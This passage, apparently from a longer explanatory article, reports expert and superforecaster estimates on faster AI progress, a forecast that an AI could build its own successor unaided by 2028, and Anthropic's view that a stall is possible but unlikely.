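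Forecasters disagree about which is more likely. In a METR survey from August 2025, experts gave a median chance of 20 per cent that the combined growth of computation and algorithmic efficiency would triple its pace by 2029, while superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction, gave 8 per cent. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60 per cent chance that an AI will be able to build its own successor without help by the end of 2028. The two questions are different, since an AI could build its successor unaided but no faster than people would. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that the company considers a stall possible but unlikely, and that the causes it names are limits on energy and chips or progress levelling off by itself, not the size of the program.
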